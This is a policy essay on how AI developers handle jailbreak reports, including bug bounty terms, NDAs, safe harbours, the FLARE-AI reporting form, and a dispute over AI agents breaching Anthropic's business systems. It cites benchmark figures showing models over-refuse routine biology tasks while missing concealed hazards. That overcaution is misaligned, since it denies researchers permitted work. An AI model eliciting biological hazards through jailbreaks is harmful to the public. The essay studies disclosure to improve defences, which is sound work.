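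In October 2026, Anthropic and Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disagreed publicly about whether Cathedral had followed the rules when it used AI agents to test Anthropic's systems under the company's bug bounty. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), published by eSecurity Planet, reported that the agents got into business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. They found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), which relied on the *Washington Post*'s account of Cathedral's draft report.

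Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These held some business contact details and basic user account records, but Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity, and of overstating what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, wrote that no one had independently confirmed either account.

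Only one of Anthropic's two complaints, the one about disclosure, bears on good faith. Researchers often exaggerate the importance of their findings, and neither the Justice Department's definition of good faith nor HackerOne's excludes those who do. In this case the problem was also real. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Post*'s invitation. He judged the findings significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the *Post*'s article, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

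Incomplete disclosure would be serious, because a company that doesn't know what an outsider touched can't fully repair the damage or warn the people affected. Cathedral's reported defence concerns how much data it took, so it doesn't answer this charge. But in its reported statements, Anthropic doesn't specify what Cathedral left out.

It is also unclear whether Cathedral showed enough restraint. The 2024 draft requires a tester who comes across other people's data to stop and report immediately. Cathedral reached salaries, job offers and private messages, which are plainly other people's data, and that variety suggests its agents continued after the first exposure. Cathedral could reply that they had to continue to show how far the route led. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

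Cathedral's motives were probably mixed. It sells AI security tools to the government and to companies, and people familiar with the matter told the *Post* that it wanted to highlight the security problems of leading AI developers. One founder, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic while he was the Pentagon's chief data officer. HackerOne's definition of good faith, like the Justice Department's, requires access to be "solely" for security research. Read strictly, that word would exclude anyone who also wanted publicity or money, including most bug bounty participants. Cathedral's conduct once it had access is better evidence of good faith than its motives are.

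Scope further complicates the case because Anthropic could authorise access to its own data in the third-party tools, but not attacks on the suppliers' products. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral turned to those tools after spending several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Cathedral said it had notified the suppliers, and it withheld their names for security reasons.

Anthropic's bounty rules leave the decision to Anthropic, which is one of the parties. HackerOne's approach would be fairer, but it wouldn't settle this dispute, because Cathedral appeals to best practice, Anthropic appeals to the programme's rules, and HackerOne names no one to decide between them. Cathedral and Anthropic disagree mostly about facts, so a neutral reviewer with both sides' activity logs could probably resolve the matter. The published accounts mention no lawsuit, which suggests that the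 dispute has so far somewhat harmed Cathedral's reputation but not removed its legal protection.

### Keeping a researcher's account open

A promise not to sue does little for a researcher whose account has been suspended. HackerOne's AI statement, as Help Net Security describes it, does not explicitly promise to keep accounts open, though its exemptions from terms of service might help a researcher contest a ban. The 2024 draft covers accounts in a separate technical safe harbour, under which the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. This is weaker than the flat promise not to sue, because automated systems suspend accounts and will sometimes misclassify researchers as attackers. The company would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results might harm its interests.

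Longpre and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could vet researchers in advance. A company would give access keys to universities, government bodies or civil society groups, which would authorise their own researchers and answer for any misuse traced to their keys. They propose starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US pilot programme through which AI companies already donate computing credits. As a precedent, they cite the University of Michigan, which acted as the intermediary for research on Meta's user data.

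The authors concede that a company could undermine this arrangement by accepting only a few partners or excluding its critics. They don't discuss a drawback of making the partner answer for misuse. A university that might be blamed for a leak has good reason to refuse the riskiest projects, and biological testing would be among the first it refused.

The authors propose an appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers, for companies unwilling to share control over access. The company would publish its criteria, answer appeals within a fixed time, give reasons, and reinstate any account it had penalised for good-faith research. This would have helped the artist Reid Southen in his dealings with Midjourney. But an appeal begins only after the researcher has lost access, and a slow appeal can ruin a study even if the researcher wins, because the company may have changed the safeguards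 in the meantime.

### When refusals and filters block the test

Even if a researcher's account is secure, the model may refuse to answer. A refusal is a result for someone testing whether the safeguards hold, but a problem for someone who wants to measure what the model knows about a pathogen or whether it can carry out a legitimate analysis safely. Two benchmarks from 2026 show how often models refuse biological requests and how poorly some refusals match the danger of the request.

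SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built BioTIER from 542 prompts. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote them by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds. SecureBio sorted the prompts by who should get an answer and tested 52 models from ten developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that three AI models judge each response by majority vote, and that an answer offering only general background counts as a refusal.

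BioSecBench-Refusal, from the biological software company LatchBio, tests AI agents on research tasks instead of single questions. A team of 14 experts wrote 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 "red-team" tasks, fictional projects that look ordinary but conceal a hazard. LatchBio tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent.

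| Benchmark and category | Size | What the model should do | Range of refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER: catastrophic harm | 249 prompts | Refuse everyone | From under 10% to almost 100%, counted together with dual-use research |
| BioTIER: dual-use research | 149 prompts | Refuse the public, answer verified researchers | As above |
| BioTIER: related biology | 144 prompts | Answer everyone | 0% to 25% |
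| BioSecBench-Refusal: routine | 61 tasks | Do the task | 7% to 74% |
| BioSecBench-Refusal: red-team | 46 tasks | Recognise the hazard and refuse | 1% to 62% |

In the BioTIER tests, almost every model answered almost all of the harmless questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the wrongly refused prompts were mostly close to dangerous topics. A model can also become stricter without becoming less useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% over three months, with no loss on the harmless ones, after Google added refusals at the API level, outside the model. Many models remain lax, however. In November 2026, a model called Beam scored 64.6% on the prompts that a model should refuse and still came second of 13.

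LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports much worse results. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard, and the gap widened as the biosafety level of the work rose from 1 to 3. Refusal rates on the two sets were closely correlated across models (r = 0.91). LatchBio infers that the safeguards react to surface wording. Routine tasks contain words such as "pathogen", while the red-team tasks were written to avoid obvious warning terms.

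A model can have a high refusal rate without being able to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biological research prompts, measures this ability with Youden's J, the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses at random scores about 0. The highest refusal rates in BioSecBench-Refusal were 0.62 for dangerous requests and 0.74 for harmless ones. If both came from the same combination, its score would be 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12.

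The two benchmarks give different results partly because they use different definitions of legitimate work. BioTIER's harmless prompts are ones that anybody should be able to ask. A routine task in BioSecBench-Refusal can come from a published study of a dangerous pathogen, and some of these tasks might fall into BioTIER's dual-use category, where refusing an unverified user is correct. LatchBio also designed its red-team tasks to hide the hazards, which makes a low refusal rate on them less surprising, and it has a commercial interest in models that help biologists. Whichever benchmark is more accurate, a legitimate researcher with an ordinary account can expect many refusals.

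Filters obstructed LatchBio's own research as well. On routine tasks, a filter blocked 40% of requests before GPT-5.5 could consider them, while the model refused only 4% after reasoning about the task. LatchBio then asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, to see whether reasoning improved their judgement. GPT-5.5 and Grok refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% before, but the filters had blocked so many requests that LatchBio calls the estimates preliminary. Longpre and colleagues had written in 2024 that an outsider often can't tell whether the model, a separate filter or the user interface stopped an answer.

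### Vetted access to less restricted models

BioTIER's dual-use category assumes that a developer can recognise verified researchers and give them answers it refuses to others. SecureBio likewise gives its own benchmark only to developers and verified biosecurity researchers who request it.

By 2025, AI developers had begun to make exceptions to their biological safeguards. That year OpenAI announced a special-access programme that would give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version of GPT-5, and Anthropic said it could exempt vetted customers from its biological filters. Both arrangements are meant for people who want to use the models for biology, not for independent testing of the safeguards.

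OpenAI runs a network of outside red teamers, which CyberScoop described in 2026. OpenAI vets applicants, commissions the work and chooses which members do it. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse. These schemes give testers permission that ordinary users lack, but OpenAI chooses both the people and the questions, and it can turn away a researcher whose work might embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues wanted independent vetting to replace this arrangement.

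### Would bad actors claim the protection?

Longpre and colleagues argue that these promises would not protect someone who wants a weapon and claims to be a researcher, because protection depends on what people do, not on who they say they are. A person who claims it has to show afterwards, in court if necessary, that they kept to the rules. Someone who broke the law, kept a vulnerability secret in order to use it, or passed dangerous material to others would fail that test. The company could still sue them, and it would remain free to block misuse. This argument comes from an earlier proposal to protect research on social media platforms.

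The reply is convincing for the legal safe harbour, even in biology. A promise not to sue leaves every filter on, so a malicious user can't get any answer that they couldn't already get. The lack of a waiver of the terms of service is also unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack.

The reply is weaker for the technical safe harbour, because suspending an account can prevent harm, while a later judgement can only assign blame for it. If a company had to leave a suspicious account open while it investigated, someone posing as a researcher could use that time to collect more answers. Longpre and colleagues partly accept this, acknowledging that it is hard to tell researchers from malicious users and that companies may need to review exemptions from moderation in advance. Their draft also allows a company to suspend an account first and reinstate it later.

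Judging conduct afterwards gives the least protection when one leaked answer could do serious harm, because no court can make people forget hazardous guidance. A leak can also happen when a researcher has acted carefully and in good faith, for example if someone hacks their email account. A good-faith test is based on the researcher's intentions and conduct, but the danger in this case comes from the material they hold.

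SecureBio found that even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts, and it puts such models only about four months behind closed ones in capability. Supporters of broad access could therefore argue that a malicious user has little reason to pose as a researcher, since dangerous information is available elsewhere. But this argument would count equally against having any safeguards on closed models, and it is weakest for the newest models, whose extra capabilities most need testing.

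The protection should therefore vary with what the researcher has to handle. A company can safely give the legal promise by default to anyone who tests in good faith and reports in confidence. In biological cases, it could suspend an account before reviewing the case, provided that a person reviews the suspension within days and restores access to genuine researchers. It should vet researchers before giving them access with the filters removed, and set rules for how they store and delete the answers.

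Vetting would not have helped the researcher in the invented case, who found the prompt while using an ordinary account, before having any reason to apply for vetting. They would depend on the default legal promise, a quick appeal and a programme that covered the finding.

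## What AI companies' reporting programmes accept and forbid

Few programmes would cover the finding in the invented case. Most AI vendors that take vulnerability reports do not mention AI flaws in their policies, and five leading developers exclude jailbreaks from their main public bounties. OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for universal jailbreaks in biology, but they pay only accepted researchers who have signed an NDA.

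### A survey of 264 AI vendors

The 2025 survey that found no reporting channel at 36% of AI vendors also shows how the others treat AI flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), another version of the survey paper, takes its sample from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. It uses these lists rather than companies' own descriptions because many firms advertise AI while using little of it. The sample has 264 companies after removing duplicates.

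They then looked for each company's policy in websites' security contact files, on bug bounty platforms and through web searches. They found 168 policies, and the other 96 companies had no reporting channel. Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 units and labelled each by theme. As a check, two of them labelled the same 100 units separately and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.816).

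The paper classes 46 of the 264 vendors as proactive because they tell researchers how they treat AI flaws. It gives this share as 16%, though 46 of 264 is 17%. Another 115 (44%) are silent, meaning their policies never mention AI. The paper classes the remaining 103 (39%) as restrictive because they either turn AI reports away or have no reporting channel. Since 96 companies had no channel, most of this group must be companies that take no reports of any kind.

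A proactive vendor may still refuse reports of jailbreaks. The survey places Google and Meta among the nine most supportive vendors, for instance, because both explain in detail which AI flaws they want to hear about. Its figure of 27% for policies that accept jailbreaks is based on only eleven mentions of jailbreaks, three of which put them in scope. When vendors explained why they excluded an AI flaw, they most often cited too little effect on security (eight times), expected behaviour by the model (seven) or trouble reproducing the problem (five), and only two said they couldn't fix it.

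The study also matched the vendors to 320 incidents in a public database and found that most involved unsafe content, which many policies exclude. Journalists and users submit those incidents, so the database probably over-represents failures that are easy for the public to see. Even so, companies seem more willing to accept reports about stolen models than about the most commonly reported failures.

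The survey covers companies' published policies, which may differ from how they handle reports. Ten vendors ran private programmes whose scope only invited researchers could read, and the biological bounties are private too. The policies also change quickly. The survey found 205 AI-related changes between December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded an AI product from its bounty, and August 2025.

### Which leading developers accept jailbreaks

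Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, and that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report them. The companies' terms largely confirm this.

Google excluded jailbreaks from the dedicated AI bounty it launched in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Meta asks for reports that demonstrate a privacy or security issue in its language models, such as a way to extract training data, which rules out most jailbreaks without naming them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, describes both companies' rules in the same way. xAI directs jailbreak reports to a safety email address and keeps its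 bounty for security flaws.

OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude jailbreaks from their main public bounties. OpenAI (2026) launched its public Safety Bug Bounty in March, mainly for flaws in AI agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. It may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix. Anthropic's public bounty covers infrastructure and code, and Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks separately. Unlike the other three companies, both also run programmes for biological jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) made its programme permanent in July, and *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets out the terms of Anthropic's.

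Anyone can use a form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* to submit a universal jailbreak that elicits information on biological threats, but the form comes with no stated payment or deadline for a reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave overlook this form when they add that a researcher outside the two programmes above has nowhere safe to disclose a jailbreak for biological or other mass-casualty weapons. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic also welcomes jailbreak reports by email but excludes "adversarial testing of our models" from the policy's scope, so it is unclear whether the policy's safe harbour protects the person who found the jailbreak.

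The companies also differ on publication. Meta's *Terms & conditions* require researchers to give the company reasonable time to fix a problem before publishing. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) summarises Google's approach as "we buy bugs, not silence", though Google does ask for reasonable notice before publication.

| Programme | Jailbreaks in scope? | Who may report | Payment | NDA | Right to publish |
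|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks in biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000; less for partial success | Yes | None announced; the NDA covered all findings in earlier rounds |
| OpenAI: Safety Bug Bounty | No, with case-by-case exceptions | The public | For flaws in scope | None announced | Not stated in the announcement |
| Anthropic: model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks in biology | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent |
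| Anthropic: cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic: public form | Universal jailbreaks in biology | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated on the form's page |
| Google: AI bounty | No | The public | Up to $20,000 for flaws in scope | No | After reasonable notice |
| Meta: bug bounty | Only with a privacy or security issue | People aged 14 or over, except staff, their close families and residents of sanctioned countries | Usually at least $500 for flaws in scope | None in the public terms | After reasonable time for a fix |
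| xAI: safety address | Reports accepted by email | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated |

### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Brown and Jaycox, a security engineer and a policy counsel at Google, gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so stopping them all may be impossible.

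The first reason is weak for biology, because hazardous guidance endangers people outside the session. The other two are real difficulties in running a bounty, but OpenAI and Anthropic have found ways to run one. Brown and Jaycox accepted that jailbreaks do real harm, and said that Google planned to fund selected researchers to study them. They also reported that about one in six of the roughly 140 generative AI reports from the first year led to a fix, much the same rate as in Google's other bounties. Those reports excluded jailbreaks, so the rate for jailbreaks could be lower.

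Google prefers people to report jailbreaks through its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement. They could also file a legal complaint about the content, but Google warns on the form that it may take no action. Neither route let them describe the method behind a jailbreak, which Google would need to know to block it.

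In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its bounty for open-source software, after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. It had warned in March about AI-generated reports of bugs that didn't exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). A public bounty for jailbreaks could attract a similar rise in submissions, and staff would need biological expertise to check the answers. This is a good reason to screen the people who submit reports, but it doesn't justify stopping them from publishing later.

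### The report to xAI

Barton-Cooper says the October 2025 email that received only an automated reply went to the address xAI lists for reporting jailbreaks. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI invites people to report safety issues and promises, "We take every report seriously."

This is one person's account of one report, and Barton-Cooper is campaigning for better reporting rules. The account is specific enough for xAI to dispute, but we can't tell from it whether anyone at xAI read the email or changed the model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may keep companies quiet, because a record of a known danger could help someone who later sues for negligence. They draw this from a warning by legal scholars in 2024 and offer no evidence that xAI reasoned this way, and a shortage of staff to read reports would explain the silence equally well.

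A researcher who gets no reply can't tell when it is safe to publish. The only way to learn whether the jailbreak still works is to try it again, which breaks the terms of service a second time.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI used to take Google's position. In its 2024 bounty terms, OpenAI said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and it refused to pay for jailbreaks. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

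OpenAI changed its approach to biology in July 2025. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required researchers to find a single prompt that would make ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set the same task for newer models and added the condition that the prompt must not trigger the company's moderation. A fourth announcement made the bounty a continuing private programme.

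| Announced | Model in scope | Questions to clear with one prompt | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | Five, on biology | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, plus GPT-5.5 until 27 July | A set biosafety challenge; number not announced | $50,000 |

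OpenAI's fixed list of questions deals with much of what troubled Google. Because OpenAI pays for clearing the whole list, it doesn't have to decide how harmful each jailbreak is or whether two are alike. In the first three rounds, it promised the top reward only to the first person to clear the list. The first two rounds also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts.

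A shorter list of questions is easier to clear by luck. If a prompt had an 80% chance of getting past the safeguards on each question, independently of the others, it would clear all ten questions in about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰) and all five in about 33% (0.8⁵). A real jailbreak would probably succeed or fail on related questions together, which would narrow the gap. OpenAI also changed the subject matter and the product between rounds, so the number of questions alone isn't enough to tell whether the challenge became easier.

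Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and in 2025 they also had to submit a 150-word plan. OpenAI reviews the applications and separately invites people from a list of red-teamers it trusts. Everyone it accepts signs an NDA. In the first three rounds, the NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. The second team to clear the question list in one of those rounds was not promised the top reward but still had to keep its findings secret. The July 2026 announcement does not describe the NDA's scope.

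Researchers no longer have to wait for the next round, because applications are now rolling. The higher reward may matter too, since FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol costs at least $14,000, which is a lot to spend on a report that may earn nothing. The biological reward is more than OpenAI's maximum for a critical security flaw but still less than its maximum for an exceptional one. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that a critical flaw in a core product now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses and an exceptional one up to $100,000.

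### Anthropic's closed and open programmes

Anthropic began paying for jailbreaks a year before OpenAI. In August 2024, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons, and the following year it offered up to $25,000 in a similar round. Both rounds tested safeguards that the company had not yet released.

Anthropic's current programme runs continuously, tests safeguards already in use and concentrates on biology. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions and free access to its most advanced model with the protective filters in place. Participants therefore have permission to do this testing, unlike people with ordinary accounts. Anthropic pays up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and grades the answers at its sole discretion using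 an internal rubric.

Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not disclose the questions, the details of the filters, the models they tested, or any jailbreak, even one the company has resolved. Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks is far more open. The company announced the programme when it restored access to Claude Fable 5, which the US government had reportedly suspended over an alleged cyber jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. It is drafting a severity scale for them.

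Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the programmes to outside pressure, because the government's intervention gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it could handle cyber reports well. The timing supports this explanation, but cyber and biological findings also differ in their risks. Biological guidance, unlike most attack code, stays dangerous after a fix, which would justify stricter secrecy over the model's answers. This doesn't explain why a researcher may tell OpenAI about a cyber jailbreak that also works on OpenAI's models but has no clear right to do the same for a biological one.

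### The case for NDAs and the case against

A participant in a biological bounty may end up with a working jailbreak and detailed answers to questions that specialists chose because the answers would be dangerous. The questions themselves could show an attacker what to look for. If this material became public before the company fixed the flaw, someone could use the jailbreak immediately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs address this danger.

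Keeping quiet about a jailbreak may also be justified after the company has resolved it. A fix can be partial, so a full description of the old prompt could help someone find a similar one that still works. An NDA that lapsed as soon as the company announced a fix would not guard against this.

But neither company has announced an end date for the secrecy, though Anthropic sets deadlines for disclosing the flaws it finds in other organisations' software. Jailbreaks are harder to fix permanently, but a deadline still puts pressure on the company to act. An NDA without one lets the company decide alone whether the public ever hears of the flaw. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, developers like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, so they have an interest in keeping flaws quiet.

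The NDAs also leave it unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same flaw. In its public disclosure policy, Anthropic encourages researchers to report a shared vulnerability to every affected company and promises never to restrict such reports. But its closed programme forbids disclosing any jailbreak elsewhere without consent, and a signed NDA would probably override a general policy. OpenAI's announced terms make no exception for other developers, and neither company's public terms make one for governments. The signed agreements may contain exceptions that the public terms omit, but researchers can't count on that when deciding whether to apply.

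NDAs may also drive away some of the people best able to find these flaws. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite critical comments about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round on the forum Hacker News. One user was interested in the work but thought an NDA was a lot to ask, and others complained that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission. A handful of comments can't show how many capable researchers stay away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead, which is what the NDAs are meant to prevent.

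Most of the dispute is about which facts need protecting. The prompts and answers could help an attacker, and there is little reason ever to publish the answers. Knowing that a model had a universal biological jailbreak last spring, and that the company took four months to block it, would help an attacker much less and could be useful to customers, regulators and other developers. The current NDAs treat both kinds of information alike.

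### A narrower NDA

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or a set disclosure period had ended, whichever the agreement specified. They could also notify government bodies at any time and report a jailbreak to every developer whose models it affects.

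This would preserve the best reason for having an NDA and remove most of the objections to it. Without a set period, a company could postpone publication for years by saying that its fix was incomplete. But if the jailbreak still worked when the period ended, attackers could learn from even a general description that a weakness remained. A short extension for flaws that the company can show it is still repairing would reduce that risk.

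"General terms" would need a definition too, because naming a family of techniques might help a skilled attacker considerably while telling the public almost nothing. Google already comments on drafts that researchers share before publication, and a biological programme could make this review compulsory. The company should be able to ask researchers to remove hazardous detail, but not the fact that the flaw existed or how long the repair took. An outside biologist could settle disagreements over what counts as hazardous.

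Under the present terms, the researcher in the invented case would probably do best to send every affected company a brief notice, without the prompt or the answers, before signing anything. Joining OpenAI's or Anthropic's programme first could bring a reward, but warning the others might then be a breach of contract. The narrower NDA would remove that conflict, though it would not oblige the other companies to read the warning.

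## How a report reaches every affected developer, and how long it stays secret

After every company has been warned, someone still has to check that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, tell anyone else it affects, repair the models, and decide when to publish and whom to credit. For a software bug, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can manage most of this. Jailbreaks have no equally established coordinator, so the researcher in the invented case would probably have to manage this alone, with no agreed date for ending the secrecy.

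### Twelve places to send a report

For their *FLARE-AI* survey of twelve reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Four of the systems belong to developers: one each to Google and Anthropic, and two to OpenAI. The others belong to security coordinators such as CERT/CC and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, public databases of AI failures, Mozilla's AI bounty platform and the OECD. The team found five problems:

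1. Reporters struggle to find the right channel and to learn what will happen to their report. Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Only three of the twelve systems accept anonymous reports.
2. It is often unclear which flaws a system accepts, and the systems sort flaws into incompatible categories. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty.
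3. The forms ask for very different amounts of information. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while the research organisation MITRE's has 53. Developers need to know the model, its version and how the reporter reached it (a website, a programming interface or another company's product), but most forms ask only for the model's name.
4. Recipients seldom coordinate. Eight of the twelve have some process for sharing reports, but they lack a common format that software can read.
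5. Only one system, the AI Incident Database, tells reporters what to do with evidence that is illegal to possess.

The team was building a tool to solve these problems, so it had an incentive to find them, but anyone can check most of the counts against the public forms. The entry for Anthropic is already out of date because that programme has closed.

### One form, few recipients

FLARE-AI is a free web form that turns a description of a flaw into a standard report. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the form stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The answers to the other two questions determine which questions come next.

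Six items are compulsory: a reporter ID, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. A longer version has up to 30 fields, with room for steps to reproduce the flaw, evidence files and plans for publication. The consultation also changed some of the wording. A field labelled "policy violations" became "potential policy violations", because the original sounded like an admission of wrongdoing, which reporters without a safe harbour have good reason to avoid.

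The form treats a biological jailbreak as an ordinary case of possible malicious use, and the paper describes no special warning for it. A careless reporter could therefore attach hazardous guidance and send it to a dozen organisations. The design does limit access by giving developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public information.

Reporters can enter a session identifier instead of attaching the answers, and the developer can use it to find the conversation in its own logs. The researcher in the invented case could give each company the identifier for the session on that company's model, so the company could see the dangerous answers without anyone emailing them.

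The reporter downloads the finished report and chooses who should receive it. The software suggests recipients based on the models named in the report. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy. The paper says reporters can choose from dozens of recipients, but when the tool launched on 1 July 2026 it was a demonstration that could deliver to only "a few organizations" (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). The reporter still had to send the file to everyone else on the list.

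CERT/CC is the most useful connection. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that a FLARE-AI report can enter VINCE, CERT/CC's case-management system. CERT/CC specialists review the report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also issue a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability.

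That connection became less certain within three months. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reports that CISA launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, on 17 September and hosts it itself. CISA planned to move active cases within weeks, but it is unclear whether FLARE-AI's link moved too. CISA describes the new system as a tool for vulnerabilities that may receive a CVE number, which jailbreaks seldom do. Longpre and colleagues could cite only two CVE entries for machine learning.

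There is little evidence yet of how much people use FLARE-AI, and neither the paper nor the launch announcement gives a count of real reports. The developers tested prototypes by asking security researchers to report flaws they had already found, and fixed the difficulties that came up. They left for future research how the tool affects the number of reports and the speed of handling them.

### Checking reports during a flood

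A developer has to reproduce a flaw before acting on it. The developer may be unable to do so even when the report is genuine, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and the developer may have updated the model since the researcher tested it. A biological report also needs expert readers.

AI-written reports leave these readers with less time. In July 2026 GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of them (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google's pause in October had a similar cause. Jailbreaks could make the problem worse, because anyone can reword one slightly and submit it as new. Security researchers raised this with the FLARE-AI team and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. Sending a bad report to many companies also multiplies the work it creates.

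Suppose a team can check 40 reports a week but receives 200. After two weeks, 320 reports are waiting. If the team takes them in order, a genuine report that arrives then waits eight weeks, so a 45-day embargo would end before anyone had read it.

Private schemes and identity checks can shorten the queue, but they favour people the company already knows over a stranger with one important finding. Companies could screen the reports instead. Software could use a session identifier to check whether a model had given an answer that its safeguards should have blocked, and a person could read the confirmed cases first.

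Senders can also help. Anthropic agrees on a manageable pace with software maintainers before reporting many bugs to them, and supplies a patch where it can. Its shorter deadlines don't apply to AI-found bugs that no person has reviewed. The same rule would suit jailbreaks, because a reporter who has checked nothing shouldn't be able to start a countdown.

### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Companies mostly grade jailbreaks themselves, often using rubrics that outsiders can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers dispute the severity even of FAR.AI's findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

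The most detailed public scale is the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, which Anthropic published in July 2026 after working on it with industry partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores four things:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
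- Breadth: how many different attack tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

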